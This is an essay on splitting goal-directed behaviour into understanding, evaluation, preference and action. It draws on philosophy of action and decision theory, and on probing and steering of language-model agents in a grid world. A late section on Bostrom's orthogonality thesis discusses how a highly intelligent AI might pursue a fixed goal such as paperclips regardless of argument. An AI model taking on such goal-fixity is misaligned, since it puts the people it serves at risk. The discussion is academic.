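# Understanding, evaluation, preference and action as parts of goal-directed behaviour in artificial agents

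## What the four parts are and how they are looked for in a machine

Behaviour is goal-directed when it depends on what the agent expects it to bring about and on how much that result matters to the agent. A woman walks to the kitchen because she thinks there is water there and because she is thirsty. If either were not the case, she would stay in her chair. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have long explained such behaviour by dividing it into what the agent understood, valued, preferred and did. They disagree about how many parts there are, and about whether the parts exist inside the agent or only in an observer's description of it. Researchers now apply the same division to artificial agents, mostly language models that act in some environment, because an agent that misunderstood its situation needs a different fix from one that understood it and still did the wrong thing.

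A small case shows the division at work. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, put a language model in a 9 × 9 grid that it sees as printed text. Here is a smaller grid of the same kind:

```
# # # # # # #
# K . A # G #
# . # . # . #
# . . . D . #
# # # # # # #
```

A is the agent, K a key, D a locked door, G the goal, and # a wall. The agent can move LEFT, RIGHT, UP or DOWN. It picks up the key by entering the key's cell, and the door blocks it until it has the key. A move into a wall leaves it where it was. The shortest route takes ten moves and starts with LEFT, towards the key, but the agent moves RIGHT, into the wall.

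The agent may have misread the map. If it took the cell on its right for open floor, the goal would have seemed two steps away and RIGHT would have seemed the best move. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an agent can miss its goal and still act sensibly on a faulty picture of the grid.

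It may have placed no value on the goal. Then nothing made one move better than another, and RIGHT was as good as any.

It may have valued the goal and ranked something else higher, such as staying where it was. The four moves include no way to wait, so an agent that wants to stay put has to walk into a wall, and it can do this knowing perfectly well that the wall is there. (The agent that Arghal and colleagues studied showed a milder pull of this sort: it sometimes collected a key in grids with no door to open.)

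The agent may also have had the map right, put the goal first and ranked LEFT as the best move, but still output RIGHT. Okcu and colleagues describe three similar cases, in which the model collided even though it correctly answered, when they questioned it separately, that the way was blocked.

*Understanding* is the agent's information about its situation and about what each available act would bring about. Philosophers usually call this "belief". *Evaluation* is how good or bad the agent takes a single outcome or option to be, before any comparison. *Preference* is an attitude that ranks one option above another. *Action* is what the agent does, such as making a move or giving a final answer, as distinct from what it says about doing it.

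Evaluation and preference are the easiest of the four parts to confuse with each other. Suppose one agent rates the goal at 9 and staying put at 8, while another rates them at 2 and 1. Both rank the goal above staying put and will make the same choice between the two, so it is fair to ask what the different ratings add. Okcu and colleagues don't separate evaluation from preference. They use a belief about the state, a preference structure over outcomes, and a mechanism that turns the two into a move. They also caution that these terms are operational descriptions of what they measured, not evidence of human-like cognition.

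Many philosophers would add a fifth part, *intention*, which is a commitment to a course of action that the agent does not readily reconsider. An agent with an intention decides at the start to get the key, open the door and go to the goal, and keeps to that plan for ten moves, while an agent without one works out the best move afresh each time. Both may well take the same path on this grid, so it is disputable whether the fifth part is needed. The agent in the study by Okcu and colleagues sees no record of its earlier moves, so it has to rebuild any plan longer than one move from the current grid at every step.

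| Part | What it supplies | What its failure looks like | What observation would show the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Information about the grid and the result of each move | The agent takes the wall for floor | It answers "open" when asked about the cell, and stops colliding once the prompt spells out where the wall is |
| Evaluation | How good or bad one outcome is | The goal counts for nothing | Its moves stay the same when the goal changes place or disappears |
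| Preference | A ranking of outcomes or options | Staying put ranks above the goal | It keeps choosing to stay when offered a plain choice between the two |
| Action | The move itself | RIGHT comes out although LEFT ranks first | Its map and its ranking check out at the moment of choice, and it still collides |
| Intention (disputed) | A settled course over several moves | It turns back halfway to the key, then turns again | It drops its plan when nothing relevant has changed |

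One collision is not enough to tell these failures apart, because different combinations of understanding and preference can produce the same move. An agent that wants to reach the goal but fails to see the wall moves RIGHT, and so does an agent that sees the wall and wants to stay where it is. To distinguish them, the experimenter has to change the setup, for example by removing the wall on the right. The first agent then still moves RIGHT, while the second switches to UP, where there is still a wall to stop it.

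### What "separable" can mean

People who say that these parts are separable, or deny it, may mean any of four things.

People who call the parts separate may mean that they are *distinct in concept*, so that a full account of one does not settle the other. For example, we could know where the agent believes everything is and still not know whether it wants the goal. Argument alone can establish this distinction, which implies nothing about how the agent's machinery is organized.

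A stronger claim is that the parts can *vary independently*, meaning that two agents can match in one part and differ in another. Parts can be distinct in concept without varying independently. For example, having three equal sides and having three equal angles are different properties, but every triangle with one also has the other. Someone could likewise hold that valuing an outcome and preferring it are different but always occur together.

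The parts may also have *distinct inner states* that carry them. An agent can lack these even though its map and its goal seem to vary freely. The grid that Okcu and colleagues use has 142 valid states, counting the agent's position, the key and the door, so a table with 142 lines, each pairing a state with a move, could play it perfectly. Changes to the table could make the agent seem to want the key more than the goal, or seem to have overlooked a wall, even though no line of the table holds the map or the goal.

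Finally, an intervention may be able to *change one part without changing the others*. In *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, the psychologist Saul Sternberg (2003) made this the criterion for dividing a mental process into modules. Two parts of the process, A and B, count as modules if and only if each can change independently of the other. To show this, an experimenter needs one manipulation that affects A but not B and another that affects B but not A.

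Sternberg's examples include an experiment by Osman and colleagues that tests a distinction close to the one between choosing a move and making it. Six people saw a character on the left or right. Its side indicated which hand to use, and whether it was a letter or a digit indicated whether to respond at all. An awkward pairing of sides and hands shifted the time taken to select a hand by 121 milliseconds and the time taken to decide whether to respond by about 3. Making letters and digits harder to tell apart shifted the decision time by 43 milliseconds and the selection time by 2.5. Large effects like these are easier to establish than the absence of an effect, because a small effect may fail a significance test only because the data are noisy. Sternberg notes that the 2.5 milliseconds is compatible with a true effect of up to 15.

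He also separates pure measures, which reflect only one process, from composite measures, which reflect several. The move in the grid is a composite measure because the map, the values and the ranking all contribute to it. An experimenter who uses a composite measure also needs a rule for how the contributions combine, and that rule is part of the theory being tested.

Sternberg's modules are processes that unfold over time, so passing his test does not show that two parts occupy different places. Kersten (2016), in *Process vs. Processor Accounts of Stage Models*, warns against reading the modules as components in space. Parts that are separable in any of these senses also need not be modular as the philosopher Jerry Fodor defined the term. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind*, his definition lists nine features, including fast processing and a fixed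 neural architecture.

### How a language model agent works

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. It draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the input, and repeats. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a language model as a stochastic function *f*: 𝓛 → Δ(𝓛), from an input text to a probability distribution over output texts, where 𝓛 is the set of all token sequences up to some maximum length.

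Because the action is drawn at random, a model that gives LEFT a probability of 0.95 and RIGHT 0.05 will choose RIGHT and walk into the wall about once in twenty such decisions, even if nothing is wrong with its map or its values. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

Between input and output lie the model's layers. At each layer the model computes a long list of numbers for every token, its *activations*. In gpt-oss-20b, the OpenAI model in both grid studies, the list has 2,880 entries per token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe this list as a shared channel that every layer reads and adds to:

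*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + attention(*h*ₗ₋₁) + MLP(*h*′ₗ)

Here *h*ₗ is the list after layer *l*, and *h*′ₗ is the list after the attention step has added to it. Attention mainly brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP, a small network, transforms the information at each position. Training fixes the model's weights, but the activations are computed anew for each input, so if the model has anything like a map of this particular grid, it should be in the activations.

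Many models write out reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* goes back into the model as input, so it can shape the answer, but it may not accurately describe the computation that produced the answer. In the grid, it can be well over a thousand tokens long for a single step.

A language model becomes an agent through *tool calls*. It writes text in a fixed format that names an action, and a surrounding program carries out the action. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), the model writes a call to a weather function with "Vienna" as the location, and the program queries the weather service and adds the result to the model's input. In the grid, the model writes RIGHT in the required format, and the program updates the board and prints it again. Tool calls can make up most of what an agent writes. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that they made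 up 87.8 to 98.2 per cent of output tokens for one model, Gemma, with reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, thinking took up 45.8 to 67.6 per cent of output tokens.

The surrounding program also supplies a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before everything else, as *Inference after coding agents* (2026) explains. These instructions can help set the model's *persona*, the character it plays in a conversation, which is a helpful assistant by default. If asked whether it wants to reach the goal, a model playing a helpful assistant will very likely say yes, because that is what the character would say. This answer may or may not also describe whatever selects the moves.

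### How researchers study one

The simplest method is to ask the model. Okcu and colleagues have a list of 38 questions, such as whether the cell to the agent's right is a wall. But each question is a new run of the model, and in that run the model may work out an answer that played no part in the original move.

Forced choices test a model's preferences without relying on its description of itself. The researcher offers two outcomes and records which one the model chooses, or interrupts its reasoning, requires it to pick one of the four moves, and records the probability of each. A ranking inferred from choices rather than statements is called a *revealed preference*. As with the two agents at the wall, inferring a preference from a choice requires an assumption about what the agent believed its options were.

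Other methods go inside. A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read one piece of information from the activations. To find out whether the activations register an open door, they run the model on many grids, save the activations *h* from one layer, label each example with the truth, and fit

*ŷ* = *g*(*Wh* + *b*)

where training adjusts *W* and *b*, and *g* turns the raw score into a prediction. Then they try the probe on states it has not met. If it does well, information about the door is present in the activations.

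A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. Later layers may never use it, and Barez and colleagues mention that it may be left over from earlier processing. The probe may also be detecting something else. In the small grid, the agent can reach the right-hand side only through an open door, so a probe for "the door is open" could score well by detecting the agent's position. A powerful enough probe may even compute the answer itself from partial information. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much better it does on the real ones. This check helps establish whether the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. The philosophical paper *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats probing as a test of whether an inner state carries information that the system could exploit, which is weaker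 than showing that the system does exploit it. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent either, since it may be present in a form too complex for the probe.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe has found, researchers have to intervene on the model, for example by deleting that information. If *w* is the probe's direction in the activations, they replace the activation vector *h* with *h* − (*h*·*w*/‖*w*‖²)*w*, which removes the component along *w*, and then measure the model's performance. If performance drops, the information probably contributed to it, but if nothing changes, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

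*Steering* adds a direction, whereas the previous method removes one. A common procedure averages the activations from each of two contrasting sets of examples, takes the difference *v* between the averages, and runs the model with *h* + α*v* in place of *h*, where α sets the strength. If the behaviour shifts as predicted, and shifts less under a random direction of the same length, that is evidence that the direction influences behaviour, but weaker evidence about what it represents. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can disturb several features at once or produce the expected behaviour through an unintended mechanism, and that a direction found on one task may fail on another.

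Steering comes close to the kind of intervention Sternberg asked for, provided the experimenter measures more than the agent's moves. Suppose steering along some direction stops the agent from walking into the wall. It may have corrected the agent's map, raised the value it places on the goal, or made it less likely to output the word RIGHT. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to check whether the agent's answers about the wall changed while its ranking of outcomes stayed the same, and then find a second direction that changes the ranking but not the answers.

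## The view that belief and desire are enough

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A woman who works out that there is water in the kitchen will stay in her chair unless she also wants some. Philosophers call modern versions of this idea the Humean theory of motivation, which needs only two parts, belief and desire. "Desire" here covers thirst, ambition and a sense of duty, and includes the agent's evaluation of outcomes. Preference follows from belief and desire together, and action follows from preference.

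The philosopher Sinhababu defends an especially strong version. He claims that every action requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, but no other mental state. He also claims that reasoning can change what someone desires only if it starts from something she already desires. On his view, a woman who wants to stay healthy may reason her way to wanting to exercise, but reasoning from facts alone could not have given her the desire to be healthy.

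### Reasons as causes

When the philosopher Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many philosophers thought that a person's reasons could not be causes of what she did. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives him most of the credit for ending that consensus. Davidson (2001) reprinted the paper in *Essays on Actions and Events*. It defines an agent's *primary reason* for an action as a *pro attitude* towards actions of some kind, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. A pro attitude can be a lifelong principle or a passing whim, and the agent doesn't have to think the action worth doing. Davidson's example is a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint but never thinks it a good idea, even when he gives in.

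A primary reason explains an action only under a particular description. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch to light the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. This is one action with several true descriptions. His wish for light explains why he turned on the light, but it isn't a reason for alerting the prowler. Similarly, if a key happens to lie on an agent's path to the goal in a grid, "it picked up the key" is a true description of one of the agent's moves, but the agent may have had no reason to pick up the key.

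Davidson's argument that reasons are causes depends on what "because" means when we explain an action. Someone can have a reason for doing something, do it, and still not have done it for that reason. Suppose a man wants to annoy his neighbour and knows that his drumming will do it, but tonight he drums because he has a concert tomorrow. Both reasons fit the drumming equally well, so something else must determine which one he acted on. On Davidson's account, he acted on the reason that caused him to drum.

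Davidson's opponents held that a reason explains an act by placing it in a wider pattern. We understand why a driver raises his arm, for example, once we learn that he is approaching a turn and signalling. Davidson agrees that this redescribes the act, but the driver could have had every reason to signal and still have raised his arm for some other reason. This challenges his opponents to explain "because" without appealing to causes, but it doesn't prove that they can't. If Davidson is right, explaining an action means making a causal claim that evidence can support or undermine. To explain a language model's move by a good reason in its chain of thought, we would then have to show that the reason made a difference to the move.

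### What separates a belief from a desire

Humeans usually tell belief and desire apart by their *direction of fit*. The idea goes back to a story by Elizabeth Anscombe, which Sobel and Copp (2001) quote in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's basket has margarine but his list has butter, the mistake is in his shopping, whereas if the detective's list has butter, the mistake is in the list. A belief is like the detective's list, because it ought to match the world, while a desire is like the shopper's, because the agent tries to make the world match it.

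Michael Smith turned this picture into a definition of belief and desire, and used it to argue that every motivating reason includes a desire. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Smith (1987) says that a belief that the door is open tends to disappear when the agent perceives that it is shut, while a desire that the door be open tends to survive and to dispose the agent to open it. *Motivating reasons* are the reasons that actually move people. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate them with a man who is standing on someone's foot. He has good reason to get off, but his motivating reason for staying put is that he wants to hurt the other person and believes that this hurts. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, sets out the steps of Smith's argument. Having a motivating reason means, among other things, having a goal, which means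 being in a state that the world must fit, and being in such a state is desiring something.

Sobel and Copp think the definition fails because of the word "perceives". An experienced driver on a hot, dry road sees what look like puddles but has no tendency to conclude that the road is wet. A perception removes a contrary belief only if the agent takes the perception to be accurate, which is itself a belief, so the definition is circular. They also describe a football fan who wants the 49ers to win but stops caring once they start losing. Her desire disappears in the face of contrary facts, although under the definition only a belief should do that. Others have tried a normative version, on which a belief *should* change to fit the world, whether or not it does. Sobel and Copp object that this version assumes the difference between a belief's being true and a desire's being satisfied, which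 it was supposed to explain.

These are good objections to direction of fit as a definition, but they are weaker against it as a rough test, because Smith spoke only of tendencies. An experimenter can still tell an agent that a door is shut and see whether it stops describing the door as open, starts looking for the key, or does both. As the puddles example shows, though, an agent that carries on as before may simply distrust the message.

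### How belief and desire yield a preference

Expected utility theory makes the combination of belief and desire exact. It belongs to decision theory, the field in which Davidson did much of his early work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*. Beliefs become probabilities, and desires become numbers called *utilities*, one for each outcome. The expected utility of an act *a* is

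EU(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s*) · *u*(*a*, *s*)

Here P(*s*) is the probability that the agent gives to a state of the world *s*, *u*(*a*, *s*) is the value to the agent of doing *a* in that state, and the sum runs over all the states. The agent prefers the act with the highest total and performs it. (This simple form assumes that the act has no influence on which state obtains.)

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to take an umbrella and gives rain a probability of 0.3. Carrying the umbrella is worth 8 in any weather. Going without it is worth 10 if the weather stays dry and 0 if it rains.

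| | Rain (0.3) | Dry (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Go without | 0 | 10 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7 |

The agent takes the umbrella. If a better forecast lowers the probability of rain to 0.1, the value of going without rises to 9 and the agent leaves the umbrella at home. It also leaves the umbrella at home if the probability of rain stays at 0.3 but it minds getting wet less and values getting wet at 5, because going without is then worth 8.5. As with the collision in the grid, the choice alone doesn't show whether the probability or the value has changed.

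The less the agent minds getting wet, the likelier rain must be before it takes the umbrella. The threshold is a rain probability of 0.2 when getting wet is worth 0, and 0.4 when it is worth 5. The calculation uses only probabilities and utilities, so a Humean needs no separate ingredient called preference. On this view, preferring the umbrella is the same thing as its having the higher total. The utilities have no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every utility, or doubling them all, leaves every choice the same, so the 8 does not mean that the agent finds carrying an umbrella good in any absolute sense.

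The step from preference to action is less secure. Davidson discusses a law proposed by the philosopher Paul Churchland. Roughly, if an agent wants something, believes that a certain act is the best way to get it, wants nothing else more and is able to do the act, then it does so. Davidson objects that the agent may never put the belief and the desire together. People often believe two things and fail to draw the obvious conclusion, and the same can happen with a belief and a desire. A man who knows that it will rain and hates getting wet may still leave home without his umbrella because he didn't think. The agent in expected utility theory always combines its beliefs and desires, but a real agent needs something to combine them, like the separate mechanism that Okcu and colleagues include in their account of the grid agent.

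### When the right causes work in the wrong way

Davidson also found a problem in his own theory. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire have caused the movement that they would justify, yet he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

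Some deviant causal chains go wrong outside the agent. In a case Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed to deal with such cases by requiring that events roughly follow the sequence the agent had reasoned out, from trigger to bullet to wound. This doesn't help with the climber, whose chain goes wrong before he moves. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to be the agent's reasons for it.

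Many of the replies require the right kind of control. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt described a driver who lets his car coast downhill. The driver does nothing to move the car, but he is in control because he would step in if it began to stray. Frankfurt offered this as an alternative to causal theories, but causal theorists then adopted it. In their version, belief and desire must start the movement and keep guiding it while it happens. Christopher Peacocke proposed a related condition in 1979, that the details of the movement must depend on the details of what the agent is trying to do. If the climber had wanted to let the rope out slowly, an intentional release would have been slow, but his nervous release would have happened the same way whatever he had in mind.

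These conditions deal with the climber but are harder to apply to stranger cases. A neuroscientist might read a paralysed man's wishes and stimulate his muscles to carry them out exactly. The man's movements would then depend on his wishes in every detail, but it is unclear whether he would be the one making them. Still, control has the advantage that an experimenter can test for it, for example by moving the key while an agent is heading towards it. An agent in control of its movements will change course.

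Control doesn't obviously require a third kind of mental state. The climber who lets the rope out on purpose has the same desire throughout and keeps updating his beliefs about his hand and the rope. Control theorists add a requirement about how these states connect with the movement. Davidson moved further from the two-part view. In 1963 he expected intending to be easy to explain in other terms, but he later regarded it as the basic notion.

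### Whether belief and desire are really two

Other critics of Hume think that a single state, both belief-like and desire-like, is enough to motivate action. Philosophers call such a state a *besire*. For example, suppose someone believes that she ought to visit a sick friend. Her belief seems to be true or false depending on the facts, like any other belief, and it also seems to motivate her to go.

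Smith argued that a besire, a single state that is both a belief and a desire, would be incoherent. A perception that *p* is false would have to remove a besire with the content *p*, because it is a belief, and leave it in place, because it is a desire. Bromwich answers that the two roles can have different contents. A person who believes that adultery is wrong would give up this belief if she found a decisive argument against it. Because the belief disposes her to be faithful, rather than to make adultery wrong, it can play both roles without being incoherent.

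Smith's second argument is from depression. A depressed man may still believe that he ought to visit his friend but have no motivation to go. If the belief can persist without the motivation, they are separate states. Bromwich replies that depression affects thinking as well as motivation, and cites clinical research in which depressed people have irrational thoughts and see themselves and their future too negatively. So perhaps the man no longer fully believes that he ought to go. But Smith needs only one person who loses the motivation while fully keeping the belief, and evidence about how depressed people think in general does not rule out such a person.

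Bromwich also claims that all beliefs can motivate, including dull ones. She imagines Margot, who supposedly believes that flatback turtles are endangered. But Margot shakes her head when a colleague asks whether they are, draws no conclusions from the belief, and shows no surprise on reading that it is false. It is hard to see in what sense she believes it. A Humean can accept all this and still ask why a believer would nod. Bromwich stipulates that Margot has no desire to be dishonest, but the Humean will suspect that an ordinary desire to answer honestly produces the nod.

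### Lewis's proof

David Lewis tried to refute the idea that desire is a kind of belief by mathematics. In "Desire as Belief" (1988) he took his opponents to hold that a rational agent desires a thing exactly as strongly as she believes that it would be good. The proof is short, and Bradley and List (2009) restate it in *Desire-as-belief revisited*. Write *p*° for the proposition that *p* would be good, U(*p*) for the strength of the agent's desire for *p*, and Uₚ(*p*) for the strength of that desire once she has learned that *p* is true. There are two assumptions:

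1. U(*p*) = P(*p*°). Desire equals belief in goodness, both before and after the agent learns anything.
2. Uₚ(*p*) = U(*p*). Learning that *p* is true does not change how much she desires *p*.

Together they give

P(*p*° | *p*) = Uₚ(*p*) = U(*p*) = P(*p*°)

so learning *p* must never change the probability that *p* would be good. But some pieces of news make this impossible. Suppose that a farmer gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.3, gives 0.5 to the proposition that rain would be good, and takes the two to be independent. A neighbour who knows both the forecast and the state of her crops tells her only this: either it will stay dry, or rain would do no good. The neighbour has ruled out one combination, rain that is good, which had a probability of 0.15. Her probability that rain would be good is now 0.35/0.85, or about 0.41. But if she went on to learn that it was raining, it would drop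 to 0. By the equation above, 0.41 and 0 should be the same number.

The second assumption seems harmless. The desirability of rain is the average desirability of all the ways it might rain, each weighted by its probability given rain. Learning that it is raining doesn't change this average, because it rules out only the possibilities without rain, which the average already excludes.

Bradley and List nonetheless argue against this assumption. They describe each possible world by a pair: the plain facts and the truth about what is good. If the agent's probability for each pair is the probability of the facts times the probability of the values, then learning plain facts never changes her beliefs about value, and both assumptions can hold together. The neighbour's news, however, mixed facts with values. Bradley and List argue that after such news it is unsurprising that hearing of rain changes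 how much the farmer wants it, and that there is no longer any reason to insist on the second assumption. Their construction fits best where *p* is a complete description of the facts, because whether rain would be good depends on further facts, such as how dry the soil is. They call the version restricted to complete descriptions the least objectionable.

*Desire, expectation, and invariance* goes further and argues that the second assumption conflicts with the standard form of the theory Lewis was using. In that form, any proposition the agent is certain of has a desirability of zero, since it can no longer be good or bad news. Learning that it is raining must therefore bring the desirability of rain to zero, whatever it was before. The paper then drops the assumption and still refutes every version of the thesis that allows only two levels of goodness. So the simple claim that Lewis attacked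 seems to be false, even if his own proof doesn't show it.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed a better claim, that a rational person desires a thing in proportion to its *expected* goodness, which takes account of both how good it might be and how likely it is to be good. This is consistent with decision theory, and Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents should both accept it. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, suggest another way to avoid the refutation. Goodness may depend partly on the agent's own state of mind, in which case "rain would be good" may express a different proposition after she learns something, and the chain of equations no longer holds. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* offers three further responses: moving to a version of causal decision theory, restricting the refutation to impossibly idealized agents,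 or denying that the formalism can express the anti-Humean view.

Even if an agent's desires perfectly matched its beliefs about what is good, this would not show whether desire and belief were one inner state or two, because two states can match when one causes the other. For example, only experiments can settle whether a language model represents truth and value along one shared axis in its activations.

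### Preferences as expectations

Active inference, a theory of the brain that Karl Friston and others developed, merges the two parts in another way. The agent has a probability distribution over what it will observe, and its preferences are built into that distribution as expectations. An animal "expects" to be warm and well fed, and when it finds itself cold it acts so as to make the expectation come true. In a common formulation, the agent chooses the plan π with the lowest *expected free energy*:

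G(π) = −E[ln P(*o*)] − (expected gain in information)

Here P(*o*) is the probability that the agent's preferences assign to an observation *o*, and E is the average over what the agent predicts it would observe under the plan.

The umbrella example shows how close this is to expected utility. The agent will learn the weather whether or not it takes the umbrella, so the information term is the same for both plans. If ln P(*o*) equals the utility of each outcome minus a constant, the plan with the lowest G is then the one with the highest expected utility, and the agent takes the umbrella as before.

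A difference of 10 in utility becomes a ratio of e¹⁰, so the preferred distribution makes being dry without an umbrella about 22,000 times as probable as getting wet. The agent's forecast still gives rain a probability of 0.3. The agent needs both sets of probabilities, but it revises the forecast when the evidence changes, whereas it keeps the preferred distribution and acts to fulfil it. This is the difference between the detective's list and the shopper's, and a Humean can reasonably say that active inference has renamed desire without getting rid of it. Supporters can claim that active inference lets an agent weigh finding something out against getting what it wants within a single sum.

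### Intelligence and final goals

Predictions about advanced AI depend heavily on whether the parts can vary independently. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so on his view a machine could be far more intelligent than any human and have making paperclips as its only final goal. He says "almost" because some combinations fail. For instance, a very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal.

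The expected utility formula shows why this seems plausible. A more intelligent agent has more accurate probabilities and searches through more acts, but the formula doesn't constrain its utilities. Sinhababu claims that reasoning can't produce a desire without starting from one. If he is right, the point would also apply to an agent that keeps getting smarter. An agent that wanted to make paperclips would find better ways to make them by thinking longer, but it would never reason itself out of wanting them.

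However, Bostrom points out that the thesis does not require the full Humean theory. Even if some moral beliefs motivate on their own, an agent could have a desire strong enough to outweigh them, or it could be highly intelligent and never form them. Its architecture might even be so alien that it contained nothing we would recognize as a belief or a desire. The thesis requires only that competence and goals can vary independently, whether or not they depend on separate inner states.

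This makes the traditional objection harder to defend. Suppose that there are moral truths, that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them, and that believing them is enough to motivate it, as Bromwich's account of belief would allow. Very intelligent agents might then all be motivated to pursue the same goals. Each of these three premises is controversial, and the objector must also show that the moral motive would outweigh the agent's other motives, because an agent that is somewhat motivated to do right may be more strongly motivated to make paperclips.

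In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) question how the word "intelligence" is used. They argue that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is plausible for *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at reaching goals that the agent never examines. But the standard argument that AI threatens humanity also has a premise about machines surpassing us in *general* intelligence, which they say would include the ability to reflect on one's goals. If the word changes its meaning between the two premises, the argument is invalid. A defender of Bostrom can answer that an agent may reflect on a goal without giving it up. The paperclip machine could follow every argument against paperclips, predict correctly which ones would persuade a human, and find that none of them bore on anything it wanted. Müller and Cannon's objection therefore depends on Hume's question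 of whether someone can fully understand a reason and remain unmoved by it.

A more practical objection is that the thesis, even if true, may have little bearing on the machines people actually build. Training shapes a language model's knowledge and behaviour together, largely from text that humans wrote about things they cared about. Knowledge and behaviour could therefore be closely correlated in such systems even if they are independent in principle. Bostrom's thesis is compatible with this, because it is about which combinations are possible and not how likely they are.

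## The view that valuing, preferring and choosing are separate steps

Some philosophers and economists think that Humeans use the word "desire" for several different states, which can conflict within one person. Psychologists have tested related divisions in rats, changing how much an animal values a food without changing what it knows about getting it.

### Valuing something and merely wanting it

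"What someone most wants" can mean what they feel most strongly driven to get or what they think is most worth having. Watson (1975) argues in *Free Agency* that the two can differ because judgements of worth and appetites are independent sources of motivation. He takes the idea from Plato, who, unlike Hume, thought that judging something good was enough to make a person want it.

One of Watson's examples is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. He wants to do this even though he sees no value in the injury, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Watson also compares two men who abstain from sex. One thinks that sex is good but that a life without it is better, so he gives something up. The other thinks his sexual urges are the work of the devil and sees no loss in abstaining. They behave alike and may feel the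 same urges, but they evaluate sex differently.

In Watson's terms, a person's *valuational system* is the set of considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, yield her judgement of what to do all things considered. Her *motivational system* is whatever actually moves her to act. The expected utility formula gives each outcome a single number, *u*, but on Watson's view it would need two, one for the outcome's worth and one for how strongly it moves her. A kleptomaniac judges by the worth of stealing that he should not steal, but he steals because he is strongly moved to.

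A Humean could reply that valuing is just a special kind of desire. Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that people identify with a desire when they also want it to be the one that moves them. Watson objects that a desire about another desire is still only a desire, and that being about a desire gives it no more authority than the rest. He adds that people deciding what to do mostly ask which course of action is worth taking, and seldom ask which of their desires they should act on.

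Watson's own account of valuing is less precise. A person's values are the ends and principles that she would, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, describe as making up a good and defensible life. What people call good or bad is poor evidence of their values. A man raised to think divorce wicked may go on calling it wicked, and feel guilty about his own, although he no longer sees any reason to stay married. A strong desire can also influence someone's judgement while it lasts. Watson admits that valuing is hard to distinguish from wanting in terms of behaviour, because valuing something partly involves wanting it. If a supposed value never motivated someone, we would doubt that she held it.

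Watson places both evaluation and preference in the valuational system, which assigns worth to outcomes and ranks them. He separates this system from what moves the person to act.

### Choices that don't serve the chooser

In "Rational Fools" (1977), the economist Amartya Sen also criticised the single notion of preference. He distinguished three motives, which Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, list as self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Sen's example, quoted in *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), is torture. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, and you will feel better once the torture stops. If the knowledge leaves you no worse off but you think torture is wrong and are ready to act against it, your concern is commitment. If two people gave the same sum to the same campaign, one from sympathy and the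 other from commitment, only the first would be serving her own welfare.

Economists had used one preference ordering to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done, and her actual choices. Sen wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool", in a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces.

Even the record of choices is hard to read without knowing what lies behind it. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking beyond the choices to objectives, values or norms. Take a guest who is offered the fruit basket after dinner. If it holds one apple, *y*, she takes nothing, *x*. If it also holds a second apple, *z*, she takes *y*. Writing C for what she chooses from each set of options:

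C({*x*, *y*}) = {*x*}

C({*x*, *y*, *z*}) = {*y*}

This breaks the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, according to which someone who picks *x* when *y* is available never picks *y* when *x* is available. But the guest's behaviour isn't odd, because they are only avoiding taking the last apple.

### Preference as a total ranking

The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks that economists need only one concept of preference and already have it. He argued this in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) and restates the case in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023). A preference is *comparative* because it ranks alternatives, and *subjective* because it ranks them as the agent understands them. It is *total* because everything that influences the agent's choice, other than her beliefs and the limits on what she can do, does so through the ranking. If Jill ranks holidays only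 by how much she would enjoy them, that ranking is partial, unless nothing else matters to her.

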